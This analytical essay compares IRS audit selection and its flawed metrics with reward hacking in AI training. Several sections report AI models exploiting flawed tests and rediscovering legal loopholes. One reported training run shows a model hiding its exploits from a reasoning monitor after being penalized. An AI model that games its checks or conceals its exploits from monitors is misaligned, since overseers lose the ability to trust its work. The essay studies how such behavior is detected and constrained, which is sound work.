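The essay *Selection vs Control* makes a similar distinction. A selection process compares fixed options and picks one, while a control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path on which each move affects what it can do next. An audit model selects tax returns but can't rewrite them, so the worst it can do is pick the wrong ones. A reinforcement learning agent can also change its environment. For example, Dharna and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and hides things under tables.

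The bandit problem is a borderline case. Pulling one slot machine's lever doesn't change the others, but the gambler keeps every win and loss, so each choice matters in itself. Henderson and colleagues model tax audits as a bandit problem. Their model leaves out how people react to an audit, such as the later compliance that Boning and colleagues measured, because their data don't follow the same taxpayers from year to year.

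The contrast also depends on whether we compare the AI agent with a scoring model or with the agency that uses it. The model can only rank cases, but the agency can change its audit methods, its deadlines and what it counts as a result, so in that respect it is more like the AI agent.

Agencies change much more slowly than models in training, though. When Beigi and colleagues restored a flawed reward, their coding model returned to frequent exploitation within 22 training steps. A political deal from 1997 still affects who gets audited, and GAO found IRS risk scores that had not changed since 2001. This slowness gives courts, journalists and inspectors time to notice a problem, but it also lets a bad target last for decades.

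### Laws as reward functions

Tax law is itself a measure that people try to score well on. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) treat regulations as reward functions and train a language model to do well under them. They built 72 simulated settings, 32 of them based on real rules without the amendments that later closed known loopholes. The model proposed strategies, a second AI model worked out the consequences, and training reinforced the strategies with the best results. The model rediscovered 61 percent of the loopholes that the amendments had closed, although nobody had told it to look for loopholes.

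That figure overstates what training contributed. The same model found 54 percent without that training when it had the same number of tries. Its pretraining data may also have included the loopholes, since Liu and colleagues took them from news reports, forums and policy documents. Whenever the model found one, the researchers added a rule against it and stopped rewarding its use, which pushed the model to find another.

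The new rules redirected the search toward subtler loopholes. If tax advisers used models like this, they might find a loophole in days that a legislature would take years to close.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Taxpayers can change their behavior when they expect an audit, whereas a software test usually stays the same however many programs it checks. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Predicting tax misreporting may instead make it less likely, because people in a trade that the IRS considers risky may expect audits and report more honestly.

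Suppose 40 percent of returns in some trade would be wrong if nobody expected audits, and each percentage point of predicted risk lowers the actual error rate by half a point. The agency predicts 40 percent, and the rate falls to 20. It retrains its model and predicts 20 percent, and the rate rises to 30. With further retraining, the rate moves to 25 percent, then 27.5, and settles near 26.7, where it matches the prediction. But if each point of predicted risk lowered the rate by a full point, the rate would swing between 0 and 40 percent forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if people respond weakly enough to predictions and the measure of prediction error meets certain conditions; otherwise, it may never settle.

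A model that has settled is not necessarily a good one. In a later survey, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare such a model to an echo chamber, because the data it helps produce never show that it is wrong, even if another model would do better. In one example from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), methods that look for a stable model find the worst model.

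Deterrence also makes the hit rate misleading. In the example, audits have reduced wrong returns from 40 percent to about 27 percent, but an agency that judges itself by hits would see its audits of the trade becoming less productive. It might move its auditors to people who ignore the threat of an audit, because the hit rate among them stays high.

### Making people easier to predict

A system can also improve its score by changing the population it is scored on. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change in an algorithm's data caused by the algorithm's own behavior. For example, a news site can predict clicks better by learning what its readers like, but also by changing their tastes or driving some of them away, so that the remaining readers are easier to predict. Such shifts can be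 good, as when a collision-warning system prevents the crashes it predicts.

Krueger and colleagues tested when a learner would use this second route. Their program had to predict two random numbers, and the best guess for each was zero. But if it guessed more than 0.5 for one of them, the other would vary less next time and be easier to predict. The program didn't learn this trick under ordinary training, which reduced only the current error. The researchers then trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. These programs often used the trick, even though success was measured the same way.

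Managers do something similar when they keep the audit programs with the best results and drop the rest. Suppose 100 people claim a tax credit and 20 of the claims are wrong. If fear of audits leads 30 of the 80 honest claimants to stop claiming, the share of wrong claims rises from 20 to 29 percent. The hit rate of random audits rises too, although auditors are no better at finding errors. Managers who kept the program for its hit rate would be rewarding it for scaring honest people away. This is plausible because the research that Wyden cited found that audited families left credits unclaimed, but that research doesn't show that honest claimants leave more often than others.

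In a simulated news site, copying the best performers made predictions more accurate and changed the readers' interests more. The simulation assumed that articles influence readers, so it can't show how strong the effect is on real sites.

### Whether recording silence as guilt is tampering

Manheim and Garrabrant call it metric manipulation when someone sets a measure directly without affecting the goal, as when a teacher changes students' grades. The IRS's rule for default findings looks similar, because the record improves when a taxpayer doesn't respond, even though no examiner has established what the person owed.

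The two failures differ in some ways, however. People without the right documents have less reason to reply, so silence is weak evidence of an error. Claimants also generally have to prove that they qualify, so refusing an unsupported claim can be legitimate even if refusals are a poor measure of noncompliance. Finally, the planning model didn't write the rule and can only favor audits that the rule makes look successful, whereas a coding agent that edits a test changes the measure itself.

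The agency's managers would come closer to tampering if they extended the rule to another kind of audit in order to lower the no-change rate, because they would be changing the measurement to improve the score. Their motive would be hard to prove, but using the rule only where they had to report that rate would be evidence of it.

Wang and Huang's proof assumes that the agent can't affect the evaluation. They conjecture that a capable enough agent would start to weaken the evaluation, by producing work that is harder to check, once this earned more reward than doing more of the work. If so, improving the evaluation might not be enough, because the agent could undermine it faster than designers could repair it.

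### Which remedies should transfer

| | Tax audits | Fraud detection | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who optimizes | Planners, with a scoring model | Managers or paid contractors, with a scoring model | A training algorithm |
| What they can alter | Choice of returns, audit method, rules for recording results | Choice of claims, cutoff, definition of fraud | The agent's behavior, and through it sometimes the test |
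| How they learn the truth | Random audits, which miss well-hidden income | Victims' reports, random checks, court cases | Separate tests, human review |
| Who adapts | Taxpayers and their advisers | Fraudsters | The agent, during training |
| Who bears the harm | Honest people under audit, and the public that loses revenue | People under needless investigation, and victims of missed fraud | Users, and anyone who relies on the work |

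Random checks should also work for AI. A developer can have people review a random sample of an agent's work, including work that passed every test. A tax agency should train its model on its random audits, because the model can only rank returns. But a developer should keep some reviews out of training, because putting every review into the reward gives the agent another measure to exploit.

Wang and Huang suggest that designers list the qualities that matter, estimate the real worth of each, and compare it with the weight each has in the reward. Agencies could use the same check, since it doesn't require an AI system. It would quickly show that a no-change rate gives no weight to the amount of tax found or to later compliance.

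Monitoring written reasoning can help detect when an AI agent exploits its reward, but most audit models, such as random forests, produce no reasoning to monitor. The detector in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) caught 83 percent of exploits while wrongly flagging 5 percent of other runs. A version trained without the agents' reasoning caught only 23 percent at the same false alarm rate.

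Large-scale trial and error should stay in the laboratory. A developer can let an agent exploit a flawed reward, fix the reward, and go back to an earlier copy of the agent, but a tax agency can't take back an audit. Although the agency can test new rankings on old random audits, those don't show how people would react to them.

Frequent retraining is also riskier when people respond to predictions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a remedy that limits how much a model can change at each retraining. In the example where the error rate swings between 0 and 40 percent, an agency that moved only halfway to each new estimate would reach a stable prediction of 20 percent after one step, though 20 percent would not necessarily be the best outcome.

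Krueger and colleagues tried rotating their learners among separate copies of the environment, so that none benefited from changes it had made. An agency could similarly rotate contractors among regions. The case for doing so is weak so far, because rotation largely stopped the problem in the simple tests but didn't work on the simulated news site.

Secrecy is easier to justify in testing AI agents than in selecting people for investigation. The IRS keeps its selection rules confidential, which makes them harder to plan around, and a developer can hide some tests from a coding agent for the same reason. But people who face an audit or lose a benefit have a strong claim to know how the agency chose them, as the challengers of the French score argue. That objection doesn't apply to hiding tests from an agent.

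## How designers can detect the problem

The no-change rate can fall even when the choice of cases gets worse, although IRS officials treat a low rate as a sign that they are auditing the right people. Designers therefore need other ways to tell whether a system has settled on easy cases.

### When silence counts as a hit

In its 2024 report on refundable credits, GAO objected that the IRS counts default findings as changes. Default audits include those of people who did not reply, people who replied without enough documents, and people who never signed the final report. Between 25 and 36 percent of Dependent Database audits in fiscal years 2017 to 2022 ended because the taxpayer did not reply.

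*The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners* (Guyton, Leibel and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller breakdown for nearly 1.3 million mail audits. A 2019 version reports that in just over 75 percent of EITC mail audits, the IRS refused the credit because its letter never arrived, the taxpayer didn't answer, or the answer was insufficient. The taxpayer agreed to a refusal in writing in only 15 percent of the audits.

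The table shows the 2023 figures for self-employed people.

| Result of the audit | Per 1,000 audits |
|---|---|
| IRS could not deliver its letter | 115 |
| Taxpayer never replied | 468 |
| Taxpayer replied but never signed an agreement, and lost the credit | 217 |
| Taxpayer agreed to lose the credit | 134 |
| Taxpayer formally disputed the refusal, or kept part of the credit | 5 |
| Taxpayer kept the whole credit | 62 |

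GAO asked the IRS to calculate the no-change rate in three ways. If every refusal counts as a change, the rate is 6 percent. Leaving out the undelivered and unanswered letters raises it to 15 percent (62 of 418 audits), and leaving out all the defaults raises it to 31 percent (62 of 201). The hit rate therefore drops from 94 to 69 percent.

The true error rate could be well above or below 69 percent. It was 94 percent if none of the people who defaulted qualified for the credit, and 14 percent if all of them did. IRS officials told GAO that earlier research did not suggest many of the people who never replied would have qualified, though they accepted that some would.

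People's later claims don't settle whether those who defaulted had qualified for the credit. A year after the audit, self-employed people who had agreed to lose the credit were 33 percentage points less likely to claim it than similar people whom the IRS had not audited. For people whose letter never arrived, the gap was 31 points. Guyton and colleagues call this comparison naive because the groups may differ in other ways. Anyone who loses the credit must also file an extra form to claim it again, which could discourage people who qualify. The IRS would learn more by phoning or visiting a random sample of the people who defaulted.

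Defaults can also change which audit program looks better. Suppose that in one program, 60 of 100 people never reply, and examiners find errors on 20 of the other 40 returns. In a second program, 10 of 100 never reply, and examiners find errors on 63 of the other 90. If defaults count as hits, the recorded hit rates are 80 and 73 percent, which favors the first program. Among people who replied, the rates are 50 and 70 percent.

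GAO warned that planners who rely on past results could favor auditing filers who tend not to respond. IRS research has found that Black taxpayers are less likely to respond to audits. A new scoring model, which the IRS began using in 2024, had a lower no-change rate in a pilot but also picked many audits that ended in default. The IRS also judged the pilot by revenue, which is a better measure but probably has the same flaw, since a refund withheld from someone who never replied looks like money protected.

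The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, but GAO's page on the report lists them as open. The replies on that page date from January 2025, when the IRS planned to present the three no-change rates at a review that June.

### Testing the score itself

Some faults are visible without new audits. GAO found that some of the IRS's outdated risk scores differ by sex, which could skew selection. It also examined the formula the IRS used from 2009 to 2024 to rank returns that broke a rule. The formula contained 44 rules that predicted a change, each with a confidence value, and it combined the total of these values with the number of rules a return broke. Under some conditions, a return that broke all the same rules as another return, plus additional ones, could get a lower score.

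If a formula averages the confidence levels of the rules a return breaks, an extra warning sign can lower the score. A return that breaks only a rule with 90 percent confidence scores 90, while one that also breaks a rule with 60 percent confidence scores 75. A designer can test for this fault by copying a return, adding one more warning sign, and checking that the score doesn't fall. But a formula can pass this test even if all its rules are out of date.

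Designers can also check whether higher-scoring cases turn out differently when examined. Guyton and colleagues estimated each return's chance of selection from the IRS's own criteria. Audited returns had about the same mix of results whether that chance was low or high. This is a bad sign for the criteria, but the sample covered only a narrow band of risky returns and left out the very riskiest, which the IRS almost always audits. So many taxpayers never responded to their audits that real differences in compliance would also be hard to see.

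### Looking at what the system passes over

Random audits let an agency make estimates for the whole population, and they also show what its selection system is missing. The agency examines a random sample as thoroughly as the cases the system selected, then compares the two groups on both hits and the outcome it cares about, such as tax collected.

A random sample can easily miss rare, large violations. If one return in 1,000 hides a very large sum, a random sample of 1,000 returns has a 37 percent chance of including no such return. Sampling large cases more heavily helps, provided the agency weights the results to correct for the oversampling.

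An agency with random audits can also measure how much its model's choices overlap with an oracle's. It ranks the audited returns by what examiners found, takes as many from the top as it has the capacity to audit, and counts how many of those the model would have chosen. Black and colleagues found a 23 percent overlap for their amount-predicting model, far above the 0.6 percent or so that choosing at random would give.

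Overlap is a harsh measure when many cases are nearly tied, because a model that picks the 101st best case instead of the 100th loses almost nothing. The money found, as a share of what the oracle would find, is a fairer measure then. Neither measure can reveal a poorly chosen target or anything examiners missed, because the oracle is built from the designers' target and the examiners' findings.

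A cheaper test is to track whether the selected cases are becoming less costly, smaller or more alike from year to year. Hours per case and money per case cover the first two. For variety, let *s_k* be the share of selected cases that belong to type *k*. The effective number of types is

*1 / (s_1² + s_2² + … + s_n²)*

An agency can measure how varied its examinations are by dividing one by the sum of the squared shares of each type of case. With four types in equal shares, the result is 4. If one type grows to 85 percent and the others shrink to 5 percent each, it falls to about 1.4, although the agency still examines all four.

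Guyton and colleagues report IRS figures that show a drift of this kind. Mail audits of returns claiming the EITC fell by 7 percent between fiscal years 2008 and 2016, from 420,879 to 391,490. Over the same period, their share of all mail audits of individuals rose from 38 to 47.5 percent, which means other mail audits fell by about 37 percent. The no-change rate for the EITC audits was 7.4 percent in 2008 and 7.2 percent in 2016, so a manager comparing only those two rates would not have noticed the drift.

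A drift toward easy cases doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because the population may have changed or the agency may have lost the staff who could do harder work. Managers can use the test to decide where to look, but they then need to compare what the last few cases of each type brought in.

### Finding what examiners miss

A system can fail because it selects the wrong cases or because examiners overlook violations in the right ones. To tell which is happening, a designer can plant cases with known violations among the real ones without telling the staff. Suppose the designer plants 100 cases, the system selects 40 of them, and examiners catch the violation in 10. The system missed 60 violations at selection and 30 at examination, so better examiners alone could catch at most 40.

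Planting violations works best if some are harder to find than others, because a system that favors easy cases will find the simple ones and miss the rest. Running invented tax returns through a test copy of a selection program is fairly simple. Testing the examiners is harder, because someone has to answer their letters and supply false records. Both tests cover only violations the designer thought of, which may be easier to find than real ones.

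Researchers use the same method to test programs that monitor AI agents. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces HackBench, a test built from records of agents doing AI research. Some of the exploits happened naturally, and the researchers added others. The monitor has to identify the exact commands that make up the exploit, so it can't score well by flagging every record as suspicious.

Designers can also estimate what examiners miss without planting anything. The IRS once compared audit findings with documents from third parties such as employers and banks, and found that auditors had missed $2.28 of unreported income for every dollar they detected. It then began multiplying the income that auditors found without such documents, typically by 3.28. But a single multiplier doesn't account for differences in skill between examiners.

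Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and its Detection*, used one equation for how much people evade and another for the fraction that examiners detect. The data came from the IRS's random audits of 1982 and 1985. In simplified form, the equations are

*N = b·x + e* (evasion, counted as zero if negative)

*D = g·z + u* (fraction detected, kept between 0 and 1)

*recorded evasion = N·D*

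Here *x* stands for features of the taxpayer, such as income and tax rate, and *z* for features of the examination, such as who did it. *e* and *u* are chance variation, and *b* and *g* are weights. The method, called detection-controlled estimation, estimates *b* and *g* as the weights that make all the recorded results most likely.

The method's information about detection comes mostly from differences between examiners. Suppose Ana and Ben examine similar returns, and Ana records violations on 40 percent of hers while Ben records them on 25 percent of his. Since the returns are similar, Ben must be detecting only about 63 percent (25/40) as many violations as Ana. The true violation rate depends on how many Ana catches. It is 40 percent if she catches all of them and 50 percent if she catches 80 percent, in which case Ben catches half.

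So the comparison shows how good Ben is relative to Ana, but finding the true rate requires an assumption about Ana or about the shape of the equations. The comparison also fails if managers give the hardest returns to their best examiners. It can't reveal violations that everyone misses, such as the offshore accounts that examiners almost never noticed in the IRS's random audits.

### Hidden tests and second measures

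AI developers have an advantage over tax agencies because they can run the same agent many times and check its work in several ways. The simplest check is to hide some tests from the agent and compare its pass rates on the visible and hidden ones. Beigi and colleagues did something similar, using a complete set of tests that did not affect the reward to expose their coding model's exploits.

Hidden tests can't expose a flaw they share with the visible ones. If code can pass the visible tests by exiting before they run, it will pass the hidden tests the same way, and the developer will see no gap between the two scores. Hidden tests also become less reliable with repeated use. A developer who compares 1,000 versions of a model on the same hidden tests and keeps the best one is selecting for high scores on those tests, even if the model never trained on them.

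A second measure is less likely to share the first one's flaws if it is of a different kind. For code, it could be a review by an experienced programmer, and for a language model trained on predicted preferences, it could be the judgments of real people. The developer plots both measures during training and investigates when one keeps rising while the other stalls or falls. If each measure wrongly accepts 10 percent of bad work, only 1 percent gets past both when their errors are unrelated, but the full 10 percent does when their errors are the same.

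Because people can review only a sample of an agent's work, developers also use programs that read the record of each run and flag likely exploits.

### How accurate automatic detectors are

*Terminal Wrench* (2026) collects 3,632 records of agents exploiting flawed tasks. A language model, GPT-5.4, rated how suspicious each of these records and 2,352 honest runs looked. It repeated the test after the agents' reasoning was rewritten to remove any mention of exploits, and again after the reasoning was deleted.

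The table gives the results, including the figures Belenky and colleagues report for rewritten reasoning. The middle column is the chance that a randomly chosen exploit gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen honest run, so guessing would give 0.5.

| What the detector could read | Chance of ranking an exploit higher | Exploits caught when it wrongly flags 5% of honest runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning and actions | 0.97 | 82% |
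| Rewritten reasoning and actions | 0.95 | 62% |
| Actions only | 0.92 | 44% |

The excellent figures in the middle column can mislead when exploits are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are exploits. With the full reasoning, the detector catches 82 of them and wrongly flags 495 honest runs, so about six in seven of its alarms are false. With actions only, it catches 44, and more than nine in ten alarms are false. A team with time to check only a few hundred alarms has the same problem as a fraud office with too many flagged claims.

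Having a large language model read every run is also expensive. Belenky and colleagues built a cheaper detector with about 14 million parameters and trained it on a laptop. They roughly estimate that it costs a ten-thousandth as much per run. When both detectors read rewritten reasoning, it caught 83 percent of exploits, more than the large model did at the same false alarm rate. When they removed the reasoning from the records without retraining the detector, it caught only 9 percent. A version retrained on actions alone did better but still missed most exploits. The exploits it caught tended to involve commands that searched for the checking program's files, while those it missed looked like ordinary browsing.

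Researchers had also prompted the agents in this collection to look for exploits. They later removed the prompt from the records, but Belenky and colleagues flagged 34 percent of the rewritten exploit runs as still referring to it, and dropped them. A detector trained on such data may partly learn to recognize agents that were told to cheat, which would not help it catch agents that cheat on their own.

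*BenchShield* (2026) found much worse performance when it tested a language model on 40 runs. The model received the task description, the agent's record and the final result, and had to judge whether each run was an exploit. It was right 36 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for a coin flip. Taking the majority answer from three attempts, it missed 65 percent of the exploits and flagged 62.5 percent of the honest runs.

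Forty runs is a small sample, but a score below chance suggests that many of these cases looked like the opposite of what they were. The researchers conclude that the agent's record is not enough. The grading program's code shows which attempts could have affected the score, and logs from outside the agent's view show whether they did. The results from *BenchShield* are a good reason for developers to give a detector both.

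Detectors can also mistake exploits for honest failures. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) examines why language models miss exploits in code. The models often treated an empty or trivial solution as poor engineering, even when given more specific instructions. They also accepted work too readily when the user in the record had approved it, or when the agent seemed aware of what it was doing. When the models did detect an exploit, they usually quoted the lines at fault, such as an answer written directly into the program.

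Telling hacking from failure is much like telling fraud from error, except that a detector can often read the agent's reasoning, while a benefits office can't read a claimant's. According to *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), more capable language models are better at telling hacking from failure. But wherever researchers tested these detectors both with and without the reasoning, all of them were much more useful with it, so it matters a great deal whether the reasoning stays honest.

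### When the detector becomes a target

Google learned by accident what can happen when a training penalty for taking shortcuts also applies to a model's written reasoning. This occurred in one small training run that was not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the outcome in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

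During training, words related to exploits became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with exploits became 26 percent more common. The share of exploits the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of exploits stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

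A developer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that exploitation had fallen by more than half. If exploits rose by 26 percent, as their typical features did, then for every 100 exploits at the start there were 126 at the end, and the silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. Dragan and Popa (2026) give this result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

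This was one small run, and at the end the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its exploits. But there is reason to expect the same elsewhere. A detector works because exploits leave traces that honest work doesn't. If training penalizes those traces, a model can avoid the penalty by giving up the exploit or by hiding the traces, and hiding them lets it keep the exploit's reward. If it hides them, the detector reports fewer exploits and is worse at finding those that remain.

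The danger is greatest when a model can change the detector's input without changing its own behavior. A model can easily do this with written reasoning. It is harder with code that has to pass a thorough set of tests, which is probably why exploitation fell when Beigi and colleagues used the complete tests as the reward in their experiment.

GAO's three no-change rates have the same weakness. The IRS would learn much more from them than from its single rate, as long as nobody plans audits to lower them. If managers rewarded planners for a low no-change rate among people who reply, the planners could audit more taxpayers who make small, obvious mistakes and readily admit them.

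## Which constraints work and what they cost

Even after detecting a drift toward easy cases, designers have to limit what a selector may choose or change how it is rewarded to stop the drift. Either step can reduce revenue, slow the work or cause useful discoveries to be missed.

### What the IRS promised and did

In May 2023 IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel told Senator Wyden that early internal findings supported the concern about Black taxpayers' audit rates. Werfel said the agency was considering selecting returns for "broader tax issues" instead of EITC overclaims, a change that Elzayn and colleagues had simulated. That September the IRS promised to "substantially" reduce mail audits focused on four refundable credits. It had already changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and it planned to pilot two new ways of selecting EITC returns and publish the results.

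The IRS division that handles refundable credits cut the number of EITC audits it started by 53 percent, from 183,607 in fiscal year 2023 to 86,521 in 2024, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). But the division's other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107, so its total fell by less than 1 percent. Nearly all the audits it planned were of people with incomes below $400,000, so the division mostly shifted audits from EITC claimants to other taxpayers below that threshold.

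That could still be an improvement, since Bloomquist's figures suggested that successful audits of other low-income taxpayers led to more tax. TIGTA's figures don't show what the new audits found, or how many concerned the other three credits that Werfel named.

Doing fewer EITC audits narrows the racial gap in audit rates in percentage points but not in proportion. If the IRS cut its 2014 audit rates by 53 percent, the rate would fall from 3.00 to 1.41 percent for Black claimants and from 1.04 to 0.49 percent for others. The gap would shrink from 1.96 points to 0.92, but Black claimants would still be 2.9 times as likely to be audited. To change that ratio, the IRS has to change which claimants it audits.

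The two pilots were meant to do this. One tests a machine learning model as an alternative to the Dependent Database for identifying people who don't qualify for refundable credits. It might make fewer mistakes, but it keeps the old target, and in simulations by Elzayn and colleagues, a model with that target reproduced most of the racial gap. The other pilot selects claimants whose business expenses look doubtful, which is closer to targeting all unpaid tax. But it uses only mail audits, and checking an expense by asking for receipts in a letter is much easier than uncovering unrecorded cash income that way.

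The IRS had no results from either pilot when TIGTA reported in May 2025. It expected preliminary results from the business expenses pilot that June, and results from the other about a year after its planned start in fiscal year 2025.

The IRS also improved its data by obtaining many of the parents' Social Security numbers it was missing, particularly mothers', from the Social Security Administration. Fathers' numbers were still missing more often for Black and Hispanic claimants than for White ones. The Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) reports that researchers were testing whether health insurance tax forms could fill some of the gaps. Better data should reduce wrongful selection for audit without losing revenue, but it doesn't change what the selection process optimizes for.

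### Controls without a finish line

TIGTA mainly complained that the IRS had not said what would count as success. The IRS planned to estimate the race of the people it had audited once most of the audits closed, but it had set no goal for reducing the gap and had not decided how to use the estimates. The IRS replied that it would compare future results with the gaps found in earlier studies, and agreed to monitor the demographics of the taxpayers it selected every year.

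The IRS also never issued a final plan for fiscal year 2024. For some types of audit, the number in the division's monitoring report differed from the number in the agency-wide plan, although both totals were about 251,000. If managers can revise a plan during the year without recording the change, nobody can later tell whether they kept to it.

By late 2026 the IRS had fewer people to run such controls. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the agency's AI governance team lost more than three-quarters of its staff in early 2025. The research unit that estimates taxpayers' race lost 63 people who had worked on AI, about a tenth of its staff. The IRS's list of AI projects grew from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, including 43 for tax compliance and fraud detection. One official told GAO that the agency might not use a model for prioritizing audits because it might no longer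 have the staff to carry out the audits. Others warned that fewer audits would leave too little data to retrain the models.

In September 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reported on how the IRS tests its AI. Only one of five projects had documents describing its tests, according to *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026). Managers said they had checked the data for all five but had not made documenting the checks a priority. The IRS promised to complete impact assessments for its high-impact AI as of November.

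The IRS is hiring again, with more than 4,000 new employees in 2026, but its headcount has hardly changed since the previous year's cuts (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). TIGTA considers the headcount consistent with historical levels but says the agency lost many experienced employees in the rapid cuts (Heckman, 2026, *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities*).

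### Reserving hours for hard cases

The simplest constraint is a floor, a fixed share of the budget that an office must spend on hard cases. We can calculate what a floor costs using the office with 100 inspector hours from the first section. Its type A cases take 1 hour and yield $450 on average, and its type B cases take 20 hours and yield $8,000.

| Hours reserved for B | Cases of A and B | Hit rate | Money per case | Recorded total |
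|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 and 0 | 90% | $450 | $45,000 |
| 20 | 80 and 1 | 89% | $543 | $44,000 |
| 60 | 40 and 3 | 87% | $977 | $42,000 |
| 80 | 20 and 4 | 82% | $1,708 | $41,000 |
| 100 | 0 and 5 | 40% | $8,000 | $40,000 |

Each hour reserved for B costs $50, because an hour of A brings in $50 more than an hour of B. A floor of 20 hours costs about 2 percent of the recorded total. In return, the office keeps some skill at B cases and learns what they yield. But to estimate B's success rate to within 10 percentage points, it needs roughly 90 cases, which would take about 90 years at one a year. An agency a hundred times as large that also reserved 20 percent of its hours for B could do it in a year.

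The IRS tried a floor when a 2020 Treasury order required it to audit more people with incomes of $10 million or more. The early audits led to at least $2,300 less recommended tax per hour than EITC audits did in 2021. If those hours could have gone to EITC audits, that difference is the revenue the order gave up. The loss should shrink as auditors gain experience, but if a floor lasts only a year or two, the IRS pays to train auditors and then loses the benefit.

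Managers can meet a minimum number of hard cases by choosing the simplest ones in that group, such as a rich person whose income is nearly all salary. Requiring a minimum number of hours instead prevents this but encourages slow work. Drawing some of the hard cases at random, as adaptive bin sampling can do, stops managers from choosing only the easiest.

An agency can also meet a floor in its plans but not in practice. For fiscal year 2024 the IRS planned nearly 2.5 times as many audits of people with incomes above $400,000 as it had started in an average year from 2019 to 2023, according to Fox Rothschild's *IRS Increased Audits of High Income Individuals During FY2024* (2025). It started about 1.7 times as many that year as in 2023. These comparisons use different baselines, but they are a reason to define a floor by completed work.

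### Limiting how selections are spread

A cap, the reverse of a floor, limits how much of the work can fall on one group or one type of case. A cap on expensive cases can be combined with a better target, as Elzayn and colleagues found when they held the share of business returns fixed. It can also protect revenue, because a few expensive audits can use up the budget, as happened in simulations by Black and colleagues.

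The United States has had a cap since August 2022, when the Treasury told the IRS not to use its new funding to raise audit rates for small businesses or for households with incomes below $400,000. Fox Rothschild says the IRS complied. But TIGTA did not assess compliance in its May 2025 report, and it found that the IRS had still not settled how to calculate the audit rates. The IRS uses tax year 2018 as its baseline. The audit rate for all individuals was more than three times as high for 2010 as for 2019, so a cap based on 2010 would have restrained almost nothing.

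The effect of a cap also depends on how an agency defines its categories. EITC audits made up 74 percent of the refundable-credit division's new audits in 2023 and 35 percent in 2024. If all the other audits count as a second category, the effective number of types rises from 1.6 to 1.8, close to the maximum of 2. By that measure the work became more varied, although nearly all of it was still letters to people with incomes below $400,000. A manager facing a cap could also split one kind of audit into several, each below the limit. An outside body should therefore set the categories, preferably by features that a manager can't relabel, such as the taxpayer's income and the hours an audit takes.

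How much productivity an office loses under a cap depends on what it does with the hours the cap frees. It loses little if the next-best work is almost as productive, but if its staff can do no other work well, they will sit idle or do that work badly.

### Measures that easy cases cannot all meet

A designer can set several standards that no single kind of case satisfies, instead of fixing the share of each kind. Suppose the office in the table must have a hit rate of at least 60 percent and find at least $1,500 per case. If it does only A cases, it finds too little per case, and if it does only B cases, its hit rate is too low. Of the mixes shown, only the one with 20 A cases and 4 B cases meets both standards, at a cost of $4,000 in recorded money.

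Using several standards helps only if they fail on different cases, and the IRS's can all fail on the same ones. According to TIGTA, the agency judges its new EITC scoring model by the dollars assessed, the revenue protected and the no-change rate. All three can improve when a taxpayer doesn't answer a letter, so a fourth measure with the same flaw would add little. The no-change rate among people who replied would be a better addition.

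Averages are also easy to manipulate. An office could conduct 99 audits by letter and one enormous case and still report a high average per case. Reporting the median as well would expose this, but it would also discourage rare, large cases that are worth pursuing.

AI developers can use several measures at once by training an agent on the combined scores of several reward models. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) trained a language model this way, and its true reward rose only slightly. One likely reason is that reward models trained on similar data tend to share their mistakes.

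### Pay and review

Medicare's recovery auditors earned a share of what they recovered and referred almost no fraud, which is the clearest argument for separating pay from findings. The alternative is to judge staff on how they handle cases. US law has required this in part since 1998, as TIGTA notes, by making fair treatment of taxpayers a standard in every IRS employee's annual evaluation. The law did not prevent the racial gap in audits for 2014. That isn't surprising, since the standard applies only to employees and a computer program, the Dependent Database, chose most of the EITC audits.

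A rule about pay affects the people who examine cases but not the model that selects them. Even with people it can fail, because an examiner with a fixed salary gains nothing from a hard case and may prefer an easy one that is less trouble. Managers can also bring the incentive back by promoting examiners with the best hit rates, even if pay doesn't depend on hit rates. Reviewing a random sample of closed cases for thoroughness would counter both problems, but it takes experienced staff away from examinations.

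Human review of the target takes comparatively few resources and has had some effect. The study by Elzayn and colleagues amounted to an outside review, and the pilot on business expenses follows up on one of its findings. But the review took years and required confidential tax data that few outsiders can access.

GAO reports that in February 2026 the IRS reintroduced a routine review of AI projects it designates high-impact. Tax specialists, data scientists and lawyers check that each project has followed the required practices for managing risk. A well-documented model that predicts the wrong thing could pass this review. To catch that, the reviewers would have to ask what the model predicts, who chose that target, and which cases would rise or fall in the ranking under a different one.

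A project can avoid this kind of review if it is classified as low-impact or as a pilot. A team can argue that its project isn't high-impact, though the IRS policy lets officials override that judgment. The policy also lets officials certify pilot projects to proceed without one or more of the minimum safeguards. That exemption is sensible for a short trial, but a pilot that selects real people for audit affects them as much as a permanent system would.

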